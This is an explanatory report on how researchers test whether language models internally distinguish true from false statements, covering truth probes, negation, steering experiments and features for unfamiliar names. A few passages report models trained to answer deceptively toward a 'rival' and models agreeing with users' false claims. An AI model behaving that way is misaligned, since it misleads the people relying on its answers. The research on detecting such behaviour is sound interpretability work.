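# Can a language model notice that a statement is false?

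## What is a model doing when it says that a statement is false?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Assistants such as Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and people often ask them whether things are true. Sometimes an assistant replies that a statement is false, unsupported, or about something that does not exist, such as an invented city or event. This report calls any such reply "flagging". A person who gave the same reply would normally have noticed something wrong with the statement. Whether a model has done so depends on what happens inside it and on what "noticing" means.

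### From predicting text to answering questions

The program first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". For an input text x, the model then computes P(τ | x), the probability that τ comes next, for every token τ in its vocabulary. To produce a whole reply, the program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

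Training shapes these probabilities. In the first phase, pre-training, developers run the model on huge amounts of text, including books, news articles, code and web conversations, and adjust its internal parameters, the weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Facts help with prediction, so the model can learn them without anyone entering a list. For example, a model that gives "Indonesia" a high probability after "The city of Palembang is located in" will predict text about Palembang better than one that does not. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the same point about arithmetic. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 correctly, a model needs something like long multiplication. The resulting base model simply continues text, so it will produce a falsehood where the context makes one likely, as in a novel or a list of popular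 misconceptions.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant in a second phase of training, called post-training. They format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and adjust the model's weights to make the Assistant's turns more helpful, more accurate and less harmful, often using human ratings. Marks and colleagues think the result is still a predictive model, which now predicts what one particular character, the Assistant, would say.

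When an assistant replies "That is false", those words were a probable continuation of the Assistant's turn. This explains very little, because it is true of every reply the assistant gives. If the model reliably rejects the sentence that puts Palembang in the Dominican Republic and accepts the one that puts Surat in India, something in the computation must distinguish the two. Keller and Eisenmann warn against the common mistake of inferring that the processing must be simple because the training objective is simple.

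### Activations

A language model turns input tokens into output probabilities through a stack of layers. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) examines twenty-one models, which have between 28 and 80 layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. For a sentence of L tokens, with d numbers per token, the activations at one layer form a table of L rows and d columns.

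As the text passes through the layers, each token's list takes in more of the context. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose list may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The model computes new activations in each conversation using the same weights.

Researchers with access to a model can record all of its activations, whereas each measurement from a brain scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of cells. They can also overwrite activations during a run and see how the reply changes. Much of the evidence about true and false statements depends on one of these two methods.

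### Training cutoffs and search tools

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains nothing, or almost nothing. Developers sometimes publish a second, earlier date. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page for a larger model that includes Haiku 4.5 in a comparison, gives February 2025 as Haiku 4.5's "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The two dates probably differ because people keep writing about an event for months and years afterwards, so the training data contains less about the last months before the cutoff. A post-cutoff claim is a statement, true or false, about an event after the training cutoff.

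A search tool lets the model use information from after its training cutoff. Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains that the model first outputs a search query instead of an answer. Anthropic's servers then run the search and add the results to the model's input. The model may search again before it writes a reply with citations. In one example, a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, the model searches for "claude shannon birth date", and its reply cites a Wikipedia page from the results. The added text changes the model's activations, but its weights stay the same.

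According to Anthropic, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and other things that may have changed, and answers directly when a request draws on established facts. On that rule a claim about last month should trigger a search and a claim about Palembang should not. (Shannon's date of birth is an established fact too, so the rule is evidently a loose one.)

### Three statements and one reply

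Three statements will serve as examples throughout:

1. The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic.
2. The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates.
3. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026.

The first two statements come from the test material of Dies and colleagues. Palembang is a large city in Indonesia, while Norminsk and Jamoates are names made up by a name-generating program. The third statement is true, and it is a post-cutoff claim for Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data ends in June 2026. Every model's release comes after its own training data ends. The claim can be post-cutoff for newer models too, as it is for Claude Fable 5.2, whose training data also ends in June 2026 according to Anthropic's *Models overview*.

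Suppose that a model with this cutoff and no search tool replies "That is false" to all three. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, offer a way to describe the difference in grounds. Let K stand for everything that the model has retained from training, φ for a statement and ¬φ for its negation. With two thresholds ζ and ξ, each above 0 and at most 1, there are three cases:

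- φ counts as true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ, that is, if K gives the statement enough support.
- φ counts as false if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ, that is, if K gives enough support to the negation.
- φ counts as neither if both probabilities fall short.

Palembang belongs in the second case, where the reply rests on a conflict with something the model has learned. Assuming the model has learned that Palembang is in Indonesia, the negation has strong support, because a city is in only one country. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give an example where this assumption can fail, "The city of Bissau is in Congo." Anyone with a map can mark the sentence false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has learned nothing that conflicts with it.

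A statement about Norminsk creates no such conflict, because the model has learned nothing that supports or contradicts it. Dies and colleagues hold that a model has no basis for giving such a statement a truth value and ought to suspend judgement. That seems a little strict. If a city called Norminsk existed, somebody would probably have written about it and the model would probably have some trace of it. The lack of any trace is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that the city exists, though it would be a poor reason to doubt that a hamlet does. The example is also less clean than it was, because Norminsk now appears in published research as the name of a place that does not exist, and a model trained on recent text may have been trained on that research.

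The model's training data also has no record of the event in the Fable statement, but that is no reason to doubt the statement. The event came after the data ended, so the data would have no record of it whether or not it happened. If the statement gave the date as October 1 instead of the date in September, it would be false, but the model's training would give it almost no way to tell the two versions apart. If the model replied "That is false" to both, it would be right about the October version and wrong about the September one, on the same grounds.

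A question that allows only "true" or "false" can hide a missing record, because the model has no way to report one and may answer "false" only as the nearer of two bad options. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad find the same fault in many studies of model internals, which assume that P(φ | K) = 1 − P(¬φ | K). Under that equation, a lack of support for a statement counts as support for its negation. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, distinguish belief, disbelief and suspended belief. Philosophers dispute whether "belief" is the right word for anything in a language model.

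### Five things that "noticing" could mean

"Noticing" has the same trouble as "understanding", a word for which, as Keller and Eisenmann observe, there is no agreed definition. Somebody who asks whether a model noticed that Palembang is not in the Dominican Republic could be asking about any of the following, in order from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. The output flags the statement.
2. The model's activations differ for true and false statements.
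3. That difference causes the output.
4. The model can report the difference accurately.
5. There is some felt awareness that the statement is wrong.

The conditions are ordered only by strength, and a model could meet a later one while failing an earlier one. For example, its activations might differ for a false statement while its reply treats the statement as true.

We can tell whether a model flags false statements from its replies. A fair test has to include true statements, since a model that rejected everything would flag every falsehood. It also has to vary the context, which can change the replies greatly. Dies and colleagues put 100 statements with invented names in front of questions about real cities. In the median model, about half of the true statements that had previously come out as true no longer did. A single reply is therefore weak evidence of what the model has retained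 about a city.

Researchers usually look for a difference in activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as truth from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form a classifier can detect, but the model's later layers may not use it.

To show that a difference causes the output, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this method in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, though their study was not about truth. They added a pattern of activations associated with some concept at one of ten labelled positions in a text, without changing the text itself. They then asked the model which position they had altered, if any. Three models named the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials on average, compared with the 10 percent expected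 from guessing among the ten.

As a causal test, Zou and colleagues then repeated the altered runs, but replaced the outputs of 32 attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) with those from an unaltered run. The models answered "none" more often. This intervention could suppress the report even when components in a later layer still supplied the position, so information can be present inside a model but missing from its answer. The corresponding experiment for Palembang would copy activations from the sentence with "Indonesia" into the run on the sentence with "the Dominican Republic" and check whether the reply switches from "false" to "true".

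Accurate self-report requires still more. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions, which can be applied to the reply "I have no record of a city called Norminsk". First, the reply must be accurate. Second, it must be grounded, which means that it would change if the model's internal state were different. A model that describes itself as a transformer because its training taught it those words is accurate but not grounded. Third, the internal state must influence the reply through processes inside the model, not through the model's reading of its own earlier output. Fourth, the model must represent the fact that it lacks a record before it puts that fact into words, rather than merely tending to produce the words.

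Lindsey tested for such reports by injecting concepts into the activations of several Claude models and asking whether they detected an injected thought. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under favourable settings. Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth condition is only indirect. Zou and colleagues discuss two further objections to experiments of this type: the models may be running a general check for anomalies, and an injection may push them towards answering "yes" to any question. They respond to the second by using a task with ten positions to choose from.

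Experiments on replies, probe readings, altered activations and self-reports all concern what a model computes and outputs. None of them settles whether any subjective experience accompanies the computation, and Lindsey explicitly sets that question aside.

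## Do a model's internal states separate true statements from false ones?

A model's internal states do separate true statements from false ones when the statements are about simple facts the model has learned. A probe that reads only the model's activations can usually distinguish "The city of Palembang is in Indonesia" from "The city of Palembang is in the Dominican Republic". A probe trained for this task is called a truth probe, and the direction along which it separates true statements from false ones is called a truth direction. Researchers disagree about what truth probes detect, because other properties of a sentence tend to correlate with its truth. They also disagree about whether the model uses the same information when it replies.

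### How to build a truth probe

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Collect statements with known labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used about 1,500 sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", half of them true. Every sentence follows one template, so little else differs systematically between the two halves.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, for one token. Researchers mostly choose the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, recorded 4,096 numbers per statement at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, the layer where true and false statements differed most.
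3. Fit a linear classifier, which gives each of those numbers a weight and adds up the results.
4. Test the classifier on a new topic, such as the meanings of Spanish words. A probe that had only memorised pairs of cities and countries would fail this test.

There are two common ways to do the third step. Let x be the activations for one statement, minus the average over all statements, and let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the averages for the true and the false statements. The difference-of-means method uses

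θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(true) = σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product θ·x multiplies matching coordinates and sums them, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Logistic regression has the same form, p(true) = σ(w·x), but finds its weights w by trial and adjustment. With y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one, it looks for the w that minimises

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

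This sum grows quickly when the classifier is confident and wrong.

Suppose that a model had only two activations per statement, with these made-up values:

| Statement | Label | x | θ·x | w·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India | true | (3, 1) | 12 | 2 |
| Palembang is in Indonesia | true | (1, −1) | 4 | 2 |
| Surat is in Brazil | false | (−1, 1) | −4 | −2 |
| Palembang is in the Dominican Republic | false | (−3, −1) | −12 | −2 |

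The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so the difference between the averages is θ = (4, 0). Logistic regression instead finds the direction w = (1, −1), which cancels the city's effect on the activations, (1, 1) for Surat and (−1, −1) for Palembang. Both probes classify all four statements correctly, with positive scores meaning "true". But only θ is the difference between a false statement and its true counterpart. Adding (4, 0) to the activations for the false Palembang statement gives exactly those for the true one. Marks and Tegmark used a hypothetical case of this type to argue for the simpler method of subtracting the averages.

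On real activations, the two methods are often about equally accurate. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) needed only fifty labelled questions to find a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Logistic regression on the same examples came within 2.1 percentage points of the direction's accuracy.

Many studies report an AUROC instead of an accuracy. The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC is 1 if every true statement scores higher than every false one, and 0 if every false statement scores higher than every true one.

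### The early history and the problem of "not"

Azaria and Mitchell published one of the first truth probes for language models in 2023. Bürger and colleagues report that the probe, a small neural network trained on the activations for true and false statements about various topics, classified statements with high accuracy. Burns and colleagues used no labels. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a direction in the activations along which the two are far apart, because one must be true and the other false.

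Levinstein and Herrmann then tested Azaria and Mitchell's probe on statements containing "not", and it failed. They concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. One obvious candidate is how closely the words in a statement are associated. A probe that measured this would do very well on city statements without "not", but because "Palembang" and "Indonesia" are closely associated, it would also classify "The city of Palembang is not in Indonesia" as true.

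The separation might also reflect how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability this model gave it was 0.85 for city statements and −0.63 for their negations.

Several experiments addressed the objection. Adding negations to the city statements used for training improved the probes' performance on other negated statements. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") classified more than 95 percent of statements about Spanish words correctly in the larger models, though the two topics share no obvious shallow association. Another set of probes was trained on 10,000 texts that were neither true nor false, half ending in a likely word and half in an unlikely one. These probes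 did worse than chance on statements where the false ones tended to be more probable than the true ones, so the ordinary truth probes must have been using something other than probability.

Bürger and colleagues explained why "not" causes trouble. They found that two directions, not one, describe how truth affects the activations:

activations ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average for statements of the same topic and form, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

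A difference-of-means probe that has only affirmative training statements finds the direction t_G + t_P. For a negated statement the activations, less μ, are τ(t_G − t_P), so the probe's score is proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), a true negated statement scores −3 and a false one scores +3, so the probe misclassifies every negated statement. If the two directions have equal length, all negated statements score 0 and the probe does no better than chance. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets a researcher estimate t_G separately. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier this way for Llama-3-8B, and it reached 94 percent accuracy both on factual statements and on lies the model told in role-played situations. The general direction, t_G, also worked for statements in German and statements joined by "and" or "or",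 though the training data included neither kind.

The relative strength of the two directions depends heavily on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10 percent. In that part of the model, probes for affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negations, as the formula predicts. The two directions were equally strong at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction was stronger after that. The two-dimensional structure therefore looks like a stage in the model's processing of a sentence, which moves from something closer to association in early layers to something closer to truth in middle layers.

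This answers much of Levinstein and Herrmann's objection, but negation still causes problems in practice. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation made linear truth probes fail on medical questions, as did switching to a different collection of questions. Marks and Tegmark also concede that their statements are all simple and uncontroversial, so their probes could be detecting whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true. The work on negation doesn't rule that out, and the two would be hard to separate in a model that learned from human text.

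### How much does the wording give away?

A probe's accuracy is evidence about a model's internal states only if it is higher than the accuracy possible from the wording alone. To measure that baseline, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained ordinary text classifiers on Marks and Tegmark's statements, using counts of words and short strings of letters and no language model.

The floor was near 50 percent, the accuracy of guessing, for most of the eleven collections of statements, including 46 percent for the city statements. But it was 99 and 97 percent for the two collections of number comparisons. A sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, so a classifier can do well without comparing the numbers. High probe accuracy within those two collections is therefore almost worthless as evidence.

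Transfer to a new topic is a much better test, because the tricks of wording do not carry over. A text classifier trained on number comparisons got 49 percent on Spanish words, where the published probes got 97 percent. Garg expresses this as the share of the available room that a probe fills:

(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94

The result was similar when the text classifier and the probes were trained on city statements and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish words. The text classifier scored 50 percent, and the probes scored 96 to 99 percent.

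Two other transfers went badly. Probes trained only on affirmative statements about cities scored 75 percent on the negations in LLaMA-2-13B, but only 37 percent in the larger LLaMA-2-70B, about the same as the text classifier's 35 percent. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, the text classifier got every statement wrong and the 13B model's probe got 93 percent wrong. That probe had evidently learned something like "the bigger number comes first". So Levinstein and Herrmann were right about probes trained on one form of sentence, but wording explains almost none of the accuracy of probes trained on opposite forms and tested on a new topic.

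In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation of why a program trained to predict text would separate true statements from false ones. In their training data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so whether the text has been accurate so far helps to predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer model on such data. It memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it began to separate true from false along a line, and its predictions improved. They found a matching pattern in pretrained models, though the one-layer model shows only one way the separation could arise.

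### Facts the model recalls and facts it has to work out

A model can check all of the statements so far by recalling a fact or two. Poulis and colleagues used nine tasks to test what happens when checking takes more steps. Three tasks required recall and used plain city statements, negated ones, and pairs joined by "and". Three required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". The last three used equations with one, two or three operations, and the false answers were off by at most 10.

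Probes for the recall tasks were almost perfect from the early or middle layers onwards. So were probes for counts over two cities, probably because the model can treat "exactly 2" as "both". Results were much worse for longer lists. On five-city lists, a probe trained on five-city lists reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on two-city lists scored 0.57. Probes worked well on equations with one operation, but only in later layers. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

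One reading is that the model has no general truth direction and represents the truth of recalled facts and the truth of computed results in different places. Another is that a model with 8 billion parameters, given a single pass over the text and no room to write down intermediate steps, often fails to work out whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, so a probe would have nothing to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the model's own answers, which would have helped decide between the two readings. The five-city result somewhat favours the first, because the information was partly there and the two-city probe missed it. All four of their models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far this applies to much larger models.

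They also compared a model that only reads a statement with one that is first asked "Is the following correct?" For plain facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers. Adding the question also helped probes trained on arithmetic transfer to plain facts. The probe trained on arithmetic with two operations went from weak results to an average AUROC of 0.96. Asking for a verdict thus changes how the model organizes the information. Most of the classic results come from models that were not asked to judge the statements.

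### How many directions does truth take?

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, asked how much of the separation lies along a single axis. The study used fourteen small models from six families and pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's removes most of what the pair has in common, and the axis is the direction along which these differences are largest. Swapping the "true" and "false" labels within a pair just reverses the sign of its difference, so the method needs labels only to decide which end of the axis is true.

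For the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROCs of this axis and of a logistic regression on all the activations were as follows:

| Statements | Single axis | Full probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from two different collections | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The model correctly completed only 32 percent of a sample of the obscure facts. Vicidomini concludes that truth is close to one-dimensional for facts a model knows and more spread out for facts it doesn't. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap between the two methods grows only from 0.051 to 0.062 between the first row and the second. Vicidomini also says that the gap shrinks as knowledge increases within each family of models, but the study's own figures show the opposite for two families. Gemma-2-2b completed 36 percent of the facts and had a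 gap of 0.098, while its instruction-tuned version completed 34 percent and had a gap of 0.007.

Two other findings from the table look firmer. The first is that both methods do worse on obscure facts, as one would expect if the model has less information about them. A two-way probe must still classify every such statement as true or false, which is why Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probes have a third class for statements that are neither. The second is that a mixture of different material needs more than one direction, since the gap in the last row is 0.203.

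On a larger scale, Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that the directions for correct answers on three tests, covering science, biology and popular misconceptions, were almost perpendicular in two of three models, with cosines below 0.15. They take this to mean that models represent correctness in several independent ways.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with that inference. In Llama-3.3-70B each token has 8,192 activations at each layer, but the paper's data varied along fewer than 100 dimensions. Two directions can therefore differ along thousands of dimensions where the data hardly varies and still sort the statements in the same way. When Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by how much the activations vary along each dimension, similarity between probes predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared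 with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Armstrong and colleagues have better evidence than the cosines, because their direction for science questions also failed to pick out correct answers on the misconceptions test.

Even when a probe fails to transfer, there may be a common direction that its training data was too narrow to reveal. Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. These probes failed almost completely when the model had given a false answer to agree with a user, but a single probe trained on all the data together worked on all of these cases. They propose that models have both general and specialised truth directions. This seems the most plausible account of the conflicting results, though it predicts less than either of the simpler views.

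### Does the model use the information?

A successful probe leaves this question open, so researchers have also intervened on the activations that truth probes read.

Marks and Tegmark ran nearly the same experiment that the Palembang example calls for, using other cities. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and compared the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next word. Then they replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the statement true, and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time. Copying activations at any of three places shifted the answer towards "TRUE": the name of the city, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt. The activations at the city's name presumably represent which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt represent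 the finished answer, so the end of the statement is the likely place for a judgement about the whole sentence.

Next they steered the model, which means adding a direction to its activations during a run. They took truth directions from other topics and applied them at the end of statements about Spanish words. The size of each push was just enough, according to the probe, to turn the average false statement into the average true one. Let PD⁺ and PD⁻ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for true and false statements without steering, and PD* the average for false statements with it. The measure of success is

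(PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

For example, if false statements start at −0.8, true ones start at 0.8, and steering lifts the false ones to 0.56, the result is 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. A value of 1 means the steered model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. For true statements, they subtracted the direction and calculated the effect the same way.

| Source of the direction | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
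|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These effects are large. *MURANO* (2026), a paper about software for such experiments, reproduced selected results for the 13B model to within 0.03. The worked example suggests why the difference of means does better. Moving the false Palembang sentence from (−3, −1) along w until the logistic probe classifies it as true puts it at (−1, −3), far from any true sentence.

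The direction in the last row of the table comes from texts that are neither true nor false, yet it still changed the answers a lot. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be highly probable, with a correlation of 0.95, but they leave the question open. Some of the truth directions' effect may therefore also come from probability. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists controls that would help test this, including paraphrases that preserve the fact and pushes of the same size in random directions.

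There is less evidence about ordinary questions, which don't ask the model to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Specialised truth directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.05. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. Steering mostly strengthened right answers the model already favoured and did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones. Ying and colleagues think the general direction may be good for monitoring a model but have no causal role.

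Other experiments also distinguish detecting a behaviour from controlling it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that logistic regression was better than the difference of means at detecting deception but worse at steering it. The reverse was true for agreement with a user's false claims. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), steering a model in the same direction can have opposite effects in an empty context and late in a conversation. Vicidomini switched off components of several models and found that truth became easier or harder to detect in later layers, but did not test whether this changed the models' answers.

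The clearest negative result comes from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). After training with rewards, the model never gave a truthful answer in conversations with a "rival", but a linear probe could still recover the truth from its activations without error. Steering along the probe's direction, at any strength, produced no truthful answers in 1,000 conversations. However, the rate of truthful answers was already zero before steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase. The direction might also affect the answers of an ordinary model, even though it had no effect on one trained so hard to answer falsely.

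## How does a model tell that a city does not exist?

A model can reject the statement about Palembang because it has learned something about that city. It has learned nothing comparable about Norminsk, and nobody could list every name that doesn't belong to a city. The model therefore has to infer that Norminsk doesn't exist from the absence of any record of it. A truth probe with only two classes can't register that absence.

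Bikini Bottom, the underwater city in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, doesn't exist, but it appears in a great deal of text, much of which makes clear that it is fictional. A model can therefore deny that the city is real by recalling what it has learned, just as it recalls facts about Palembang. Denying that Norminsk is real requires some other mechanism, and researchers have found parts of one in several models.

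### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal of entity recognition, their term for whether a model recognises a name. They worked mainly with Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They took cities, films, songs and basketball players from the public database Wikidata and had the models complete facts about each one. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

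To compare the activations for the two groups, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites a token's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

The directions d and the constant b are the same for every text, while the coefficients a vary, and most of them are zero for any one token. Many of the directions match a recognisable concept, and researchers call these directions features. Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by how often it was active on the last token of a known name, minus how often it was active on the last token of an unknown one. A feature active for 90 percent of known names and 5 percent of unknown ones would score 0.85. They then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, so that it would work for cities as well as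 films. They used the same method to find a feature that was active more often on unknown names.

The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to San Francisco, LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to Anthon, "Turquoise Submarine" and the made-up player Wilson Brown.

These features affect what the model says. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction to the chat model's activations, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, many more than before. It also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name direction reduced them only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the original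 activations, so the experiment shows what the features can do more clearly than how much they normally do.

The unknown-name feature works partly through attention heads in later layers. Some of these heads normally copy facts from the name to the end of the question, where the model needs them for its answer. The feature makes them attend less to the name, so it interferes with the lookup as well as promoting a refusal. The feature had much less effect on a direct question. When asked "Are you sure you know the city …? Answer yes or no", the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little.

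The two features track whether the model can recall facts about something, not whether it exists. Anthon, for example, is a real town in Iowa. The unknown-name features were also active more often for 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. A small town, an invented city and a new song can therefore all produce the same signal. Bikini Bottom, which is fictional, presumably produces the opposite signal because a model can recall many facts about it.

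### A refusal that familiarity switches off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how recognition leads to an answer or a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and mapped which features promote or suppress which others. They then tested the map by changing features in the original model.

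One of their examples is Michael Batkin, a name that belongs to no well-known athlete. When the model simply continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produces "Pickleball". That is a sensible prediction, because the name of some sport nearly always follows such words. When a user asks the Assistant which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and replies that it can't find a definitive record of him. The map suggests that this happens in three steps:

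1. Features that respond to any dialogue between a user and the Assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. Refusal is the default.
2. The name activates "unfamiliar name" features, apparently also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognises the name, as it does with Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both of the other groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

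A program can respond to a name it has no record of by refusing to answer unless it recognises the name. It therefore doesn't have to find a gap in its knowledge.

Most of the interventions supported the map. Activating the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them for Michael Jordan sometimes made the model answer with words like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be very strong to work. Lindsey and colleagues conclude they found only part of the mechanism. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the published examples are the successes among a larger number of attempts.

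A partly familiar name can stop the model from refusing even when it doesn't know the answer. Asked for one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. For Karpathy, several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them eventually made the model refuse. So recognising Karpathy was enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper by him. Once it had begun to answer, a well-known paper from the right field was the most plausible continuation.

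A model can also recognize an entity and still get facts about it wrong. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post about the same features in other languages, steering still works in Arabic, even though the model wrongly places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

### Cells for single entities

If familiarity switches off the refusal, something must first identify the name. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that do this. (A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.) They took 200 popular people, places and other entities and put each name into phrases such as "The origin of Paris" and "The history of Paris". For every neuron they computed a score,

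S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where z is the neuron's activation at the name, compared with its usual activation on unrelated text. The score is high if the neuron responds strongly to the name and does so consistently, whatever the rest of the phrase is about.

For 99 percent of the entities, the highest-scoring neuron in Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-7B was in the first six layers. The ones for Paris and Tokyo are both in layer 1. The Paris neuron still scored highest when the researchers wrote the city's name in other languages.

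Researchers tested whether the model's recall depends on these neurons by reversing and amplifying their activations. For Barack Obama, this cut a measure of recall from 1 to 0.12, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The measure uses the model's performance with unseen names as its baseline, so the model performed almost as if it had never seen Obama's name. Of the 200 neurons tested, 131 had a similar selective effect.

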